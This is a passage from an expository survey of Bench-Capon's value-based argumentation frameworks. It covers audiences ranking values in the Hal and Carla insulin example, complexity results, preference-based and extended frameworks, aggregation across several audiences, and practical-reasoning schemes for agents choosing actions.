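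A and D are therefore objectively acceptable, and the two audiences disagree only about B and C. In Dung's framework, adding D would lead to A's defeat, because D would defeat C and leave B free to defeat A. With two values this cannot happen. If life comes first, B's attack on A fails whether or not B is itself defeated. If property comes first, D cannot defeat C, so C defeats B. Bench-Capon generalises this into a shortcut: someone tracing the attacks back from an argument can stop as soon as the path returns to a value it has already left, because nothing beyond that point can affect the result.

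The shortcut also shows what is wrong with the obvious reply to Christie:

- E (property): poverty is no defence to theft, since we prosecute starving people who steal food.

E attacks D, and A attacks E. Against an audience that puts life first, E's attack fails. An audience that puts property first already wanted Hal to pay, so it does not need E. Someone who wants to change the minds of the first audience needs another argument from life, and Bench-Capon supplies one:

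- F (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life.

F attacks A. C attacks F, because Carla is not in danger if Hal properly compensates her. For an audience that puts life first, C's attack on F fails, so F defeats A and Hal was not justified. For an audience that puts property first, C defeats F, so A is accepted. Oddly, only people who rank property above life now accept the argument that Hal was entitled to save his life.

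The oddity is partly a product of the labels. C removes the danger to Carla only if the compensation arrives as insulin, in time for her next dose. In that case it is a point about her life at least as much as about her property, but the model allows C only one value, and the attack on F fails because that value is property. (Researchers later ran experiments to see how people judge versions of this debate.)

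### Facts as the highest value

Whether Hal put Carla in danger depends on how much insulin she had, not on anyone's values. People who tell the story usually stipulate that Hal checked first and found plenty. Bench-Capon adds this as argument G, which attacks F. He then has to prevent an audience that values life over facts from ignoring G for that reason alone.

Bench-Capon's solution was to treat fact as a value that every audience ranks highest. An audience may choose between life and property, but it may not reject a fact because it would rather the fact were false. Searle made the same distinction. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later called this special value "truth". In the 2002 workshop paper, facts had no value of their own, and Bench-Capon assigned a factual argument whichever value the audience preferred.

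G defeats F for both audiences, so A is again objectively acceptable, at least among audiences that put fact first. The whole debate is as follows.

| Arguments in play | Life first | Property first | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| with D | A, B, D | A, C, D | A, D |
| with E | A, B, D | A, C, E | A |
| with F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E | E |
| with G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G | A, G |

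If nobody knows how much insulin Carla had, the framework includes a further argument H, that she was short of it. G and H attack each other and both have fact as their value, so the uniqueness result no longer applies. Each audience has two preferred extensions, one for each possible state of Carla's supplies. An audience that puts property first accepts A, C and E in either case. An audience that puts life first accepts A, B, D and G in one extension and B, D, E, F and H in the other. Bench-Capon leaves E out of this last set, but it belongs there under his definitions, because only A attacks E, and F defeats A. With E included, every audience that believes Carla was short of insulin also accepts that poverty is no defence to theft, though this makes no practical difference to an audience that puts life first.

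In a technical report version of the 2003 article, Bench-Capon turned the debate into a game. A defender tries to persuade a challenger of A, and the challenger may announce a ranking of values during play. The challenger attacks A with F, and the defender replies with C. The challenger then declares that life outranks property, which disables C. The defender wins if he can use G. Otherwise he has no answer and has not persuaded the challenger, though he can still believe A, since he may rank the values differently.

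A challenger who is free to choose any ranking has to concede only objectively acceptable arguments. The challenger, unlike the defender, may also choose between uncertain facts, so introducing H would let the challenger escape again. Bench-Capon points out that the situation changes if the two sides argue about several claims at once. In the version without G, a challenger who wants Carla to receive compensation has to put property first to protect C, and can then no longer use F against A. Speakers often use this by getting an audience to commit to a ranking on an easy question before they turn to a hard one.

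Ranking fact as the highest value keeps out wishful thinking, but it ignores how strong the evidence is. A factual argument defeats any value-based argument it attacks, unless another factual argument defeats it. A small chance that Carla was short of insulin has the same effect as a large one, because the challenger only needs H to be possible.

### Ranking the arguments themselves

Amgoud and Cayrol (2013) let preferences decide which attacks succeed before Bench-Capon did, in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation*, a 1998 conference paper that later went online. They rank the arguments directly, and an attack succeeds unless the attacked argument is strictly preferable to its attacker. This is Bench-Capon's rule without the values. Amgoud and Cayrol reverse his terms, using "defeat" for any conflict and "attack" for one that succeeds.

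Their preferences came instead from how certain the information was. They wanted to draw conclusions from contradictory information, which they sorted into layers by certainty. An argument was only as strong as its least certain premise. Suppose the top layer contains the claim *a*, the second contains the rule that *a* implies *b*, and the third contains the claim that *b* is false. The argument for *b* relies on nothing below the second layer, so it is preferable to the argument against *b*, which relies on the third.

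Amgoud and Cayrol noticed that their rule could be too permissive. If A attacks B, B attacks C, and each attacker is weaker than its target, then both attacks fail and all three arguments are accepted together. They offered a stricter definition that forbids this. Critics later illustrated the problem with an example that Modgil and Prakken discuss in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018). An expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a child argues that it isn't a Stradivarius. The child's attack fails, but if failed attacks are discarded, one can end up accepting both arguments even though they contradict each other.

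The problem is less serious for values. The expert and the child cannot both be right, but someone who lets Hal off can still believe that he infringed Carla's rights. Bench-Capon's rule makes more sense for arguments about what to do, when each has some merit, than for questions of fact. However, he gives factual arguments the same value, so attacks between them always succeed.

If every argument in a value-based framework has its own value, then ranking the values is the same as ranking the arguments. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) accordingly describes preference-based argumentation as a special case of the value-based kind. In *Audiences and Argument Strength*, Bench-Capon says his framework improved on Amgoud and Cayrol's because it represents several audiences at once, while theirs has only one ordering. That is true, but adding more orderings to theirs would have been easy. The more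 important difference is that arguments in his framework can share a value. Someone who ranks life above property has to apply that ranking to every pair of arguments it covers, and this consistency allows people with opposite rankings to agree on A.

### What the model assumes

Bench-Capon assumes that the two sides already agree about which arguments are relevant and which attack which, and his results depend heavily on this. His 2002 workshop paper analysed the same story with the same two values as the 2003 article but drew the attacks differently. In the 2002 paper, the demand that Hal replace the insulin attacks the claim that he was justified and also counters the charge that he endangered Carla. The paper also includes the argument that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. No audience accepts that Hal was justified by his need, and Bench-Capon concluded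 that Hal could take the insulin only if he could replace it before Carla needed it. In the 2003 article's chain of four arguments, every audience accepts that he was justified. "Objectively acceptable" therefore means acceptable to everyone who accepts the same arguments and attacks, and people who disagree about Hal may well disagree about those too.

The choice of values matters just as much. Someone might hold the ordinary view that life ranks above property but that Hal, once he has recovered, should pay for what he used. For this person, B's attack on A fails because saving a life matters more than keeping strangers out of a house. D's attack on C also fails, because paying the bill will not kill him. But no ranking of life and property makes both attacks fail, because the first fails only if life ranks higher and the second only if property does.

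We could avoid this by giving C its own value, such as honouring one's debts. The person would then rank debts first, life second and property third, and would accept A, C and D. But the change also allows an audience that ranks property first, life second and debts third. For that audience, D defeats C, so B survives and defeats A, which means A is no longer objectively acceptable. Everybody's agreement that Hal was justified depended on Bench-Capon's decision to assign the same value to trespass and compensation.

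Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, worked out exactly which patterns of successful and failed attacks a value-based framework can produce. They studied contexts, such as an emergency and routine planning, but the mathematics is the same for audiences with complete rankings. It must be possible to sort the arguments into groups, one for each value, that meet four conditions. Attacks within a group always succeed. For any one audience, all attacks from one group on another succeed or fail together. If attacks run in both directions between two groups, those in one direction succeed and those in the other fail. Finally, the preferences that these results imply must not form a cycle.

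These conditions are demanding. Sadowski and Chudziak considered frameworks in which each possible attack was absent or had a random pattern of successes and failures. With three arguments and two contexts, a single assignment of values could reproduce 10.5 per cent of these frameworks; with five arguments, it could reproduce about 0.003 per cent. Real disputes are not random, so these figures do not measure how often the model fits them, but they do show that it can fail to fit. Anyone who has recorded which attacks people accept can check whether values could explain the pattern.

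Giving each argument only one value was also a step back from the work on legal cases. Bench-Capon and Sartor had compared *sets* of values, so the defendant in *Young v Hitchens* could win by appealing to less litigation and productivity together. In the 2003 framework he would need a separate argument for each value. If the audience puts productivity first, the plaintiff's argument from productivity defeats the defendant's argument from less litigation. The two arguments from productivity defeat each other, and the result is a tie. The defendant's extra reason should have decided the case, but it has no effect because the framework evaluates each attack separately and never adds up arguments on the same side. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) later generalised the model so that an argument could promote several values.

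Bench-Capon also assumes that everyone accepts every value as a good. He had listed denying that a good is worth promoting as one way to attack a practical argument, but he leaves this kind of attack out of the formal model. An audience can therefore rank a value last but cannot reject it. If nothing defeats an argument based on the lowest value, the audience must still accept that argument, and it still defeats any other argument based on the same value that it attacks. For example, someone who thinks that family honour is no reason at all for doing anything cannot express that by ranking it last.

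Finally, the framework ranks values but doesn't record how much more one value matters than another, or how far an action would promote either of them. Bench-Capon and colleagues warn against confusing a value with any numerical measure of an argument's strength. For an audience that puts life first, an argument from life defeats any argument from property that it attacks, whether the threat to life is certain death or a slight risk, and whether the property is a dose of insulin or a house. Much ordinary moral argument is about these differences. Bench-Capon wrote in *Audiences and Argument Strength* that describing audiences by their values alone was an oversimplification, since people also differ in which authorities they trust, how much risk they will take and how much they mind a loss.

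## Computing acceptance and revising the framework, 2004 to 2019

Bench-Capon's procedure quickly works out which arguments to accept for an audience whose ranking of values is known. An advocate often doesn't know the ranking, and may want to find out whether any audience would accept an argument, or whether every audience would. Bench-Capon and Paul Dunne showed in 2004 that both questions are computationally hard in general. Other researchers then looked for easier cases. Several also changed the model so that people could argue about the ranking, attach several values to one argument, or treat failed attacks differently.

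### Searching through the rankings

With $n$ values there are $n!$ strict rankings, because any of the $n$ values can come first, any of the remaining $n-1$ second, and so on. Twenty values have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings. The 2004 result makes it unlikely that there is a shortcut for dealing with them. Without that result, the number of rankings would not show that the problem is hard, since twenty names have just as many possible orders and a computer can sort them instantly.

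Deciding whether some audience accepts an argument is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed ranking of values, but finding a suitable one is at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove this by turning one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, into a debate with three kinds of argument. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether each variable can be made true or false so that every clause holds.

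- Each variable has four arguments in a ring: p attacks q, q attacks r, r attacks s, and s attacks p. Here p and r promote one value, "true", and q and s promote another, "false". Each variable has its own pair of values. An audience that ranks "true" higher accepts p and r, and one that ranks "false" higher accepts q and s, so the ranking works as a switch.
- Each clause has one argument. If the clause contains a variable, that variable's p attacks the clause argument. If it contains the variable's negation, q does.
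- A target argument has all the clause arguments as its attackers. The target and the clause arguments share one further value, so these attacks always succeed.

An audience accepts the target only if it rejects every clause argument, which requires a successful attack on each. The switches must then be set so that every clause holds. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives a ranking, with the shared value at the bottom, under which the target is accepted. A fast way of finding such an audience would therefore also be a fast way of solving 3-SAT.

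Deciding whether every audience accepts an argument is coNP-complete. Here a negative answer is easy to check, because one ranking under which the argument fails is enough. The proof adds an argument that shares the target's value and has the target as its only attacker. Every audience accepts this new argument exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

The problem remains hard even when the audiences' value rankings are partly known. Suppose Labour has decided only that equality outranks enterprise, and the Conservatives have decided only the reverse. To show that Labour could accept an argument that the Conservatives never could, one has to find a full ranking for Labour that makes the argument acceptable and show that no ranking open to the Conservatives does.

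Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that the two acceptance questions are as hard as credulous and sceptical acceptance in Dung's framework. This is right for credulous acceptance, but sceptical acceptance in general belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder.

The answers can differ too. An argument might have two attackers, one promoting life and the other property, with a property argument attacking the life attacker and a life argument attacking the property attacker. Dung's framework accepts the original argument because it has a defence against each attacker. No audience with a complete ranking accepts it, because the defence that promotes the lower-ranked value fails.

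### Restricted cases

Limiting how many arguments share a value avoids the difficulty only if the limit is below three. If no two arguments share a value, both questions are trivial. An audience that ranks an argument's value highest will accept that argument, and only arguments that nothing attacks are acceptable to everyone. Dunne showed that with up to three arguments per value the questions are already hard, even if the attacks form a tree (a network with no loops), where Dung's own framework is easy to evaluate.

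Dunne conjectured that deciding acceptance would be easy if no value had more than two arguments, and also if the number of attacks between arguments with the same value were limited. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) disproved both in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, showing that the problem remains hard even when no value has more than two arguments and only one attack in the whole framework is between arguments with the same value.

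Their example of a city development project illustrates the search. Arguments a and b are about sustainability, c and d about the economy, and e and f about traffic. To find an audience that accepts a, we start with its attacker b. The two share a value, so the attack succeeds under any ranking of the values, and a must be defended by defeating b. Only d can do that, and only if the economy outranks sustainability. But c attacks d, which has the same value, and only f can defeat c, so traffic must outrank the economy. Nothing attacks f. An audience that ranks traffic first, the economy second and sustainability third therefore accepts a. Each step here has only one possible continuation, but a larger framework can have many, and a preference chosen early may block a defence needed later.

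Kim and colleagues proved that the search is manageable with two arguments per value if the arguments also divide into two camps with no attacks inside either, as in a debate where nobody contradicts their own side. The search is also manageable for any total number of arguments, attacks or values if the network linking arguments that attack each other or share a value is close enough to a tree, though this condition limits how many arguments can share one value.

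Most published examples have too few values to need these results. One analysis of the wild animal cases uses five, so a program can try all 120 rankings. The number of rankings grows quickly, however, if each person's interests count as separate values. In a 2007 version of the insulin story, Bench-Capon and colleagues replace life and property with four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's money and Carla's money. Five people with the same two interests would have ten values.

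### From a position to a ranking

If we know everything an audience accepts but not how it ranks values, we can quickly work out a ranking that explains what it accepts.

In the earlier chain about Hal, D (he need not pay) attacks C (compensation removes the infringement), C attacks B (infringing property rights is wrong) and B attacks A (he was justified). A and D promote life, while B and C promote property. If an audience accepts A, B and D but not C, B's attack on A must have failed, so the audience ranks life above property. An accepted argument must also defeat C, and D does so under this ranking. In general, each attack between accepted arguments implies a preference, and each rejected argument must be defeated by an accepted one. Finding an audience for a full list of accepted arguments is easier than finding one for a single argument, because the list already specifies which arguments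 are accepted and which are rejected.

The procedure that Bench-Capon and colleagues published for this contains an error. If a rejected argument shares a value with an accepted one, the procedure checks that some attack on the rejected argument could succeed, but does not record the preference that would make it succeed. The list {B, D} passes, since B could defeat A and D could defeat C. But B defeats A only if property comes first, and D defeats C only if life does, so no complete ranking gives this list. The error is easy to repair by building the ranking from the top, adding at each step any value whose requirements are already met by the values above it. If values remain but none can be added, no ranking exists.

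People can rarely list everything they accept before a discussion, and they may not have a ranking either. Searle thought that preferences are "typically the product of practical reasoning", so a model should not assume that people have them at the start. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore designed a dialogue that produces a ranking. The user sorts the arguments into those they want to accept, those they want to reject and those they don't mind either way. An opponent points out attacks on the wanted arguments, and a proponent answers in the least committal way available:

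1. Add an optional argument that is certain to defeat the attacker.
2. Declare a preference that makes the attack fail.
3. Add an optional argument and declare a preference that lets it defeat the attacker.
4. Add an optional argument that conflicts with the position so far, and declare enough preferences to make it fit.

Suppose Hal and Carla both have money, and the user wants Hal to take the insulin and compensate her. The opponent objects that taking it would cost Carla money, and the proponent declares that Hal's life outranks Carla's money. The opponent then objects that compensation would cost Hal money, and the proponent declares that Carla's life outranks Hal's money. The position now holds, and it required two preferences that few people would mind. If the user instead wants Hal to keep his money while Carla buys her own replacement, the proponent has to rank Hal's money above Carla's,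 which might make a user who did not think of himself as selfish reconsider.

Bench-Capon and his colleagues also use the dialogue to explain why Coleman and Christie disagree about the case where Hal has no money. Coleman, as they represent him, thinks that Hal should not take the insulin, and Christie thinks that he may. They conclude that Coleman favours Carla's interests and Christie favours Hal's. Their dialogues do not quite show this, because Coleman's requires only that Carla's life outrank Hal's money, Christie's requires only that Hal's life outrank Carla's money, and one person can easily hold both preferences. The two positions conflict over a fact, since Coleman's includes the claim that Carla has no money and Christie's includes the claim that she has some. The proponent uses these claims because adding an argument counts as less committal than declaring a preference. Adding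 arguments first makes sense when the facts are known, but when they are not, it lets people choose facts that suit their position, which Searle would call wishful thinking.

### Attacks on attacks

A dialogue can reveal a ranking without giving anyone a reason to adopt it. In 2007 Sanjay Modgil proposed extended argumentation frameworks, in which an argument can attack either another argument or an attack between arguments. *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, by Modgil and Bench-Capon, illustrates the idea with a weather forecast. The BBC predicts sunshine and CNN predicts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. Somebody says that the BBC is more trustworthy. This attacks CNN's attack on the BBC's forecast, without showing that CNN's forecast is wrong. Someone else replies that, statistically, CNN has been more accurate, and adds that statistics are a better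 basis for comparison than instinct. This last argument favours the statistical comparison, and therefore CNN's forecast of rain.

The tax dispute can be rewritten in the same way. Let A be the argument for raising tax, which promotes equality, and B the argument against it, which promotes enterprise. The rewritten version contains the following:

- A and B attack each other.
- "Equality outranks enterprise" attacks B's attack on A.
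- "Enterprise outranks equality" attacks A's attack on B.
- The two preferences attack each other.
- "The audience is Labour" attacks the attack by "enterprise outranks equality" on "equality outranks enterprise".

The only preferred extension contains A, Labour's preference and the statement that the audience is Labour. This is Bench-Capon's result in a longer form, but the preferences are now arguments, so a speaker can attack them or support one against the other. Bench-Capon and Sartor had treated precedents as evidence of a community's ranking. An extended framework can represent such evidence, which the 2003 framework could not.

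Modgil and Bench-Capon also showed how to turn these frameworks back into ordinary Dung frameworks. They replace each attack by a chain with two new arguments in the middle:

$$A \;\to\; \text{“A does not hold”} \;\to\; \text{“A defeats B”} \;\to\; B$$

In the rewritten framework, a preference that used to attack the attack from A on B attacks the argument "A defeats B" instead. Programs written for Dung's framework can then handle disputes about values without alteration. If the framework includes an argument for every possible audience, an argument is objectively acceptable exactly when it is sceptically accepted, and subjectively acceptable exactly when it is credulously accepted. The number of audience arguments again grows factorially, with $n!$ needed for $n$ values.

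The rewriting also corrects a fault that Modgil and Bench-Capon found in the 2007 dialogue, which could force a speaker to commit to a ranking even when defending an argument that every audience accepts. For example, suppose a property argument Y attacks a life argument X, another property argument Z attacks Y, and X attacks Z. Every audience accepts X, as in Bench-Capon's ring of three arguments and two values. In the new dialogue, the proponent defends X by declaring that life outranks property, and the opponent can only answer that property outranks life. The proponent then withdraws the declaration and uses Z to defeat Y. The opponent's own preference now prevents X from defeating Z, so the proponent wins without holding any preference.

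For this dialogue, Modgil and Bench-Capon leave out the audience arguments and keep only the preferences between pairs of values. They say this makes it easier to keep a speaker's preferences consistent, which is true for two values. With three, a speaker could declare that life outranks property, property outranks liberty and liberty outranks life, because no two of these declarations attack each other. Preventing this requires either checking for cycles or restoring the audience arguments.

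Extended frameworks let people argue about how values are ranked, but treat the value attached to each argument as fixed. In 2013, Verheij proposed a model in which people can also argue about which values an outcome promotes or demotes. A Conservative could then dispute that a tax rise would promote equality, instead of accepting that it would and ranking equality lower.

### Several values in one argument

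In *Preference-based argumentation*, Souhila Kaci and Leendert van der Torre let an argument promote several values, or none. This undermines the meaning of a ranking in Bench-Capon's framework, where ranking value $v$ above value $w$ means that every argument for $v$ is preferable to every argument for $w$. An argument that promotes both would have to be preferable to itself.

Kaci and van der Torre concentrate on two weaker meanings. One requires only that the best argument for $v$ be preferable to every argument for $w$. The other requires every argument for $v$ to be preferable to at least one argument for $w$. Neither settles the order of all the arguments, so an algorithm completes the ranking. For the first meaning the algorithm is optimistic and ranks each argument as high as the stated preferences allow, while for the second it is pessimistic and ranks each as low as they allow.

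The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic methods affects which arguments the audience accepts. Suppose arguments A, B and C each promote a different value, B and C attack each other, and the audience has said only that A's value outranks B's. The optimistic method ranks C's value equal to A's, so C defeats B and the audience accepts A and C. The pessimistic method ranks C's value equal to B's, so B and C defeat each other and a cautious audience accepts only A. Because the audience never ranked C's value, whether it accepts C depends on the method's default.

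*Young v Hitchens* is a good test because Bench-Capon's framework could not count both values in the defendant's favour. The plaintiff's argument promotes productivity, and the defendant's promotes both productivity and less litigation. Suppose the audience ranks productivity above less litigation. On the optimistic reading, the best productivity argument must be preferable to every argument for less litigation. The only argument for less litigation is the defendant's, which cannot be preferable to itself, so the plaintiff's must be preferable to it. The defendant therefore loses because his argument promotes an additional value. On the pessimistic reading, every productivity argument, including the defendant's, must be preferable to some argument for less litigation. Since the only such argument is the defendant's own, no order satisfies this condition.

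An audience can avoid the problem by giving each argument a private value and stating directly that it prefers the defendant's argument, but then the shared values no longer explain the preference. Bench-Capon and Sartor had avoided the problem by comparing sets of values.

### Outweighed or refuted

Critics of Bench-Capon's rule object that it lets an audience accept two conflicting arguments, such as those of the expert and the child who disagree about the violin. Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss a repair that Leila Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic proposed in 2011, which reverses a failed attack so that the argument that resisted it defeats the attacker.

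In *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, Kaci, van der Torre and Villata add another possibility, which is to ignore the preference and let the attack stand when a weaker argument attacks a stronger one. The three treatments give different results for the chain about Hal when life outranks property.

| When the attacked argument is preferable | Hal's chain, life first |
|---|---|
| Ignore the attack (Bench-Capon) | A, B, D |
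| Reverse the attack (Amgoud and Vesic) | A, D |
| Ignore the preference (Kaci and colleagues) | B, D |

Hal was unjustified only under the last treatment. Every attack in the chain runs one way, so ignoring the preference gives Dung's original answer, and ranking life first does not protect A. Bench-Capon agrees with Amgoud and Vesic that Hal was justified, but Bench-Capon's audience still accepts B, the argument that infringing property rights is wrong, while Amgoud and Vesic's reversal of the attack leads to its rejection.

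The difference can affect what Hal may do. Suppose, leaving C and D aside, that B also attacks an argument T, which says that Hal may take Carla's television because it would be convenient. The audience ranks life first, property second and convenience third. Under Bench-Capon's rule, B's attack on A fails but B still defeats T, so Hal may take the insulin but not the television. If we instead reverse the failed attack, A defeats B, nothing defeats T, and Hal may take both. A defender of reversal could split B into separate arguments about the insulin and the television, but someone would have to notice that B needed splitting, and the original rule gives the right answer without that step.

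Atkinson and Bench-Capon make a similar reply using a debate about road deaths in Britain. Speed cameras would save lives but intrude on privacy. An audience that ranks life above freedom supports the cameras, and the privacy argument becomes "ineffective", meaning that nobody acts on it even though nobody has refuted it. If the government could also save lives by educating drivers, and had the money to do so, the arguments for cameras and education would be tied, because both promote life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would then choose education, because it avoids overriding the privacy objection. The privacy argument could not break the tie if it had already been defeated.

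Their example leaves out the fact that education also has an objection to override, its cost. The choice should therefore depend on whether privacy matters more than the budget. This strengthens their general point, because the comparison is possible only if both objections survive.

Keeping both sides of a conflict need not lead to contradictory instructions. People should act only on effective arguments, and two effective arguments can never attack each other, because an attack between accepted arguments must have failed. For choices between goods, then, Bench-Capon's rule seems preferable to reversal. Questions of fact need a different treatment. (Psychologists' methods can also test whether people really accept both arguments in such cases, and later experiments did so.)

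### Combining several audiences

So far each audience has reached its own verdict. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) compare two ways for a committee to reach a joint one. The members can combine their rankings of values and work out which attacks succeed under the joint ranking, or they can each judge which attacks succeed and combine those judgements directly. Lisowski and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the arguments, the attacks and the values attached to the arguments.

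Their example is a proposal to ban diesel cars in big cities, argued from environmental responsibility. An argument from social fairness attacks it, because craftspeople could not afford to replace their vehicles. A subsidy for electric vehicles would answer that objection, but an argument from economic viability says that the city cannot afford any more costs. Other arguments concern charging stations and whether health should come before the economy. Three experts rank the four values:

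| Expert | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economy | Infrastructure | Fairness | Environment |
| 2 | Economy | Environment | Fairness | Infrastructure |
| 3 | Fairness | Environment | Economy | Infrastructure |

The Borda rule gives a value one point for each value ranked below it. The economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2. A majority vote on each attack produces the same defeats as this joint ranking. The city cannot afford the subsidy, so the objection about craftspeople stands and defeats the proposal for a ban.

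Yet two of the three experts would accept the ban. Expert 2 thinks the environment outranks fairness, so the objection fails. Expert 3 puts fairness first, so the cost argument does not defeat the subsidy, and the subsidy answers the objection. They support the ban for different reasons, and a majority rejects each reason. A committee that wants to be consistent may therefore have to reach a verdict that most of its members reject. Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine individual judgements, call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma.

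Voting on attacks can also produce a result that fits no ranking of the values. For example, three arguments with different values might form a ring in which each attacks the next, and three people might each think that a different attack succeeds and the other two fail. Each person's view fits some ranking. But each attack has only one supporter, so the majority rejects all three attacks. For all three to fail, each value would have to outrank the one before it around the ring, which no ranking allows.

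Lisowski and colleagues use Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central result about combining preferences, to prove that better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. They consider rules that keep every defeat on which all members agree, judge each attack only by who supports it, and always give a result that some ranking can explain. With three or more values, any rule that meets all three conditions in every case has to copy one member's view.

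Combining the rankings instead always gives a joint ranking, but it requires more information from the members, and that information can change the result. Two committees may agree on every defeat and still reach different joint defeats under the Borda rule, because the points also depend on where members rank values whose arguments never attack each other. Lisowski and colleagues show that any rule that respects unanimous preferences has this problem in some frameworks, unless it lets one member dictate the result. The problem does not arise if there are at most two values, or if every pair of values has at least one attack between their arguments.

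They also propose a compromise in which members submit only the attacks they think succeed. For each member, the procedure finds a ranking that would explain their answers. It then combines these rankings, so the joint result always fits a ranking. But several rankings may explain the same member's answers, and the one the procedure chooses may affect the joint decision.

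## From arguments to agents choosing actions, 2004 to 2020

Bench-Capon's framework starts from a finished list of arguments, each with a value and a set of attacks. Somebody has to write that list, and Bench-Capon's two versions of the insulin story led to different verdicts because he drew the attacks differently. From 2004, Katie Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney developed a way to derive the arguments from a description of what people can do in a situation, what would happen if they did it, and which values the results would serve. Given this description and a ranking of values, a program can produce arguments for and against each option and then choose.

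### Three reasons for catching a train

Since Aristotle, philosophers have tried to write reasoning about action as a syllogism. In Anthony Kenny's version, I have to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get me there by then, so I'll catch the 2.30. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, point out that someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be another way to get to London, catching the train may rule out something better, or the journey may have bad side effects.

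They adopted a remedy from Douglas Walton, who in 1996 had treated such reasoning as a presumption. An *argumentation scheme* is a standard pattern of argument that gives a provisional reason for its conclusion. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* that an opponent can use to challenge the argument, and the conclusion stands as long as its defender can answer them. In Walton's scheme, an agent has a goal and an action is sufficient to reach it, so the agent ought to take that action.

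Atkinson and colleagues thought that the word "goal" covered three different things. Their example is a traveller in Liverpool whose friend is in London and about to leave for Australia. He could say he is catching the 1.30 train because he wants to be in London before 4.30, because he wants to see his friend, or because friendship requires it. His alternatives to the train depend on which reason he gives. If he only needs to be in London, he could drive. If he needs to see his friend, he could go to Heathrow Airport and say goodbye there. If friendship is the point, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

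Their scheme therefore separates the new state of affairs, the goal (the features of that state that the agent wants) and the value (the reason for wanting them):

*In circumstances R, do action A, so as to reach new circumstances S, realising goal G and promoting value V.*

In the 2003 framework, a value was a label on an argument. Here it comes at the end of a chain of claims, and an opponent can attack any link.

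### The seventeen critical questions

The 2006 paper lists sixteen critical questions. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) added one about what other people will do and sorted all seventeen into three stages.

| Stage | Questions | Examples from the trip to London |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem (8) | Would the action have these consequences? Do they include the goal? Does the goal promote the value? Are the circumstances, the action, the consequences and the goal each possible? Is the value legitimate? | Would a hurried goodbye on a platform do anything for the friendship? |
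| Establishing the facts (2) | Are the circumstances as described? Will other people do their part? | Is the friend still in London? Will he wait? |
| Choosing an action (7) | Is there another way to reach the same circumstances, the same goal or the same value? Does a side effect demote this value, or a different one? Does the action also promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? | Would a telephone call do? Will the traveller miss a day's work? |

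Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare the stages to a trial, where a court decides what evidence is admissible, then settles the facts, then decides the points of law. Two agents who agree on the first two stages will generate the same arguments, so they can disagree only about how to rank values. The 2003 framework assumed that people already agreed on those two stages.

In that framework, an audience could rank family honour last but could not reject it as a value. The question of whether a value is legitimate now lets an agent reject it, but only while framing the problem. Once the agents have settled on a list of values, every value on it counts as a good.

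Whether a goal promotes a value is harder to classify. In 2006 Atkinson and colleagues treated it as a factual dispute, which investigation could resolve just as it could a dispute about cause and effect. In 2007 Atkinson and Bench-Capon described it as a difference in how agents value states of affairs. The second description seems better, at least for values as abstract as friendship, because no investigation would show whether a telephone call is enough for a friend who is emigrating.

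Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that asking what other values an action promotes challenges the justification for the action, not the action itself. Someone may agree that the traveller should go to London, but for a different reason.

They also tested the scheme as a basis for software. Their first program let two people argue using 25 types of move and checked that each move was legal. It worked, but users had to know the underlying theory to pick the right move, and an uncooperative user could stall the discussion without breaking a rule. The second program, a website called PARMENIDES, took members of the public through the justification for a government policy and let them disagree at chosen points. This gave them much less freedom but let the researchers tell whether a critic doubted the facts, the policy's effects or the values behind it.

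### Agents that each know part of the facts

The 2006 paper also shows how software agents could generate their own arguments of this kind. In its example, adapted from one by Sanjay Modgil, three agents named Jay, Kay and El have to decide on the treatment for a patient at risk of blood clots. Jay knows that the patient's platelets, the blood cells that form clots, are too sticky. Kay knows that the patient has had gastritis, and El knows that a drug to protect the stomach is available.

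Kay first proposes doing nothing, because that is cheap. She doesn't know the state of the platelets, so she assumes it is normal, since the scheme lets her assume anything consistent with her beliefs. Jay replies that the assumption is false, that doing nothing would endanger the patient, and that aspirin would help. The first of these points is factual, so its value is truth and it defeats Kay's proposal for every audience. Kay then objects that aspirin could cause an ulcer in a patient with a history of gastritis, assuming that nothing is available to protect the stomach. Her objection and Jay's argument for aspirin both appeal to safety, so the objection succeeds. But El knows that something is available to protect the stomach, and this restores the case for aspirin.

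None of the agents could have reached this conclusion alone. Letting them argue from assumptions helps because each assumption gives another agent a reason to share a fact it might otherwise not have mentioned.

Each agent in this example scores a treatment's effect on a value from −1 to 1. On cost, a cheap treatment scores 1, a moderately expensive one 0 and an expensive one −1. These scores determine whether an agent has an argument for or against a treatment, but the defeat rule uses only the ranking of the values. In 2007, Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave the scheme a more formal basis and replaced the numbers with signs.

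### A map of states and joint actions

They built that formal basis on a kind of model that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had published in 2005 for systems of several agents. The version with values is the value-labelled transition system, or AATS+V. It has the following parts:

- A finite set of states, $Q$, with one of them, $q_0$, as the initial state. Each state records which of the relevant propositions are true in it.
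- A set of agents, each with its own set of possible actions, and a rule that specifies the states in which each action is possible.
- A set of joint actions, $J$. A joint action consists of one action by every agent at the same time, whether or not they are cooperating.
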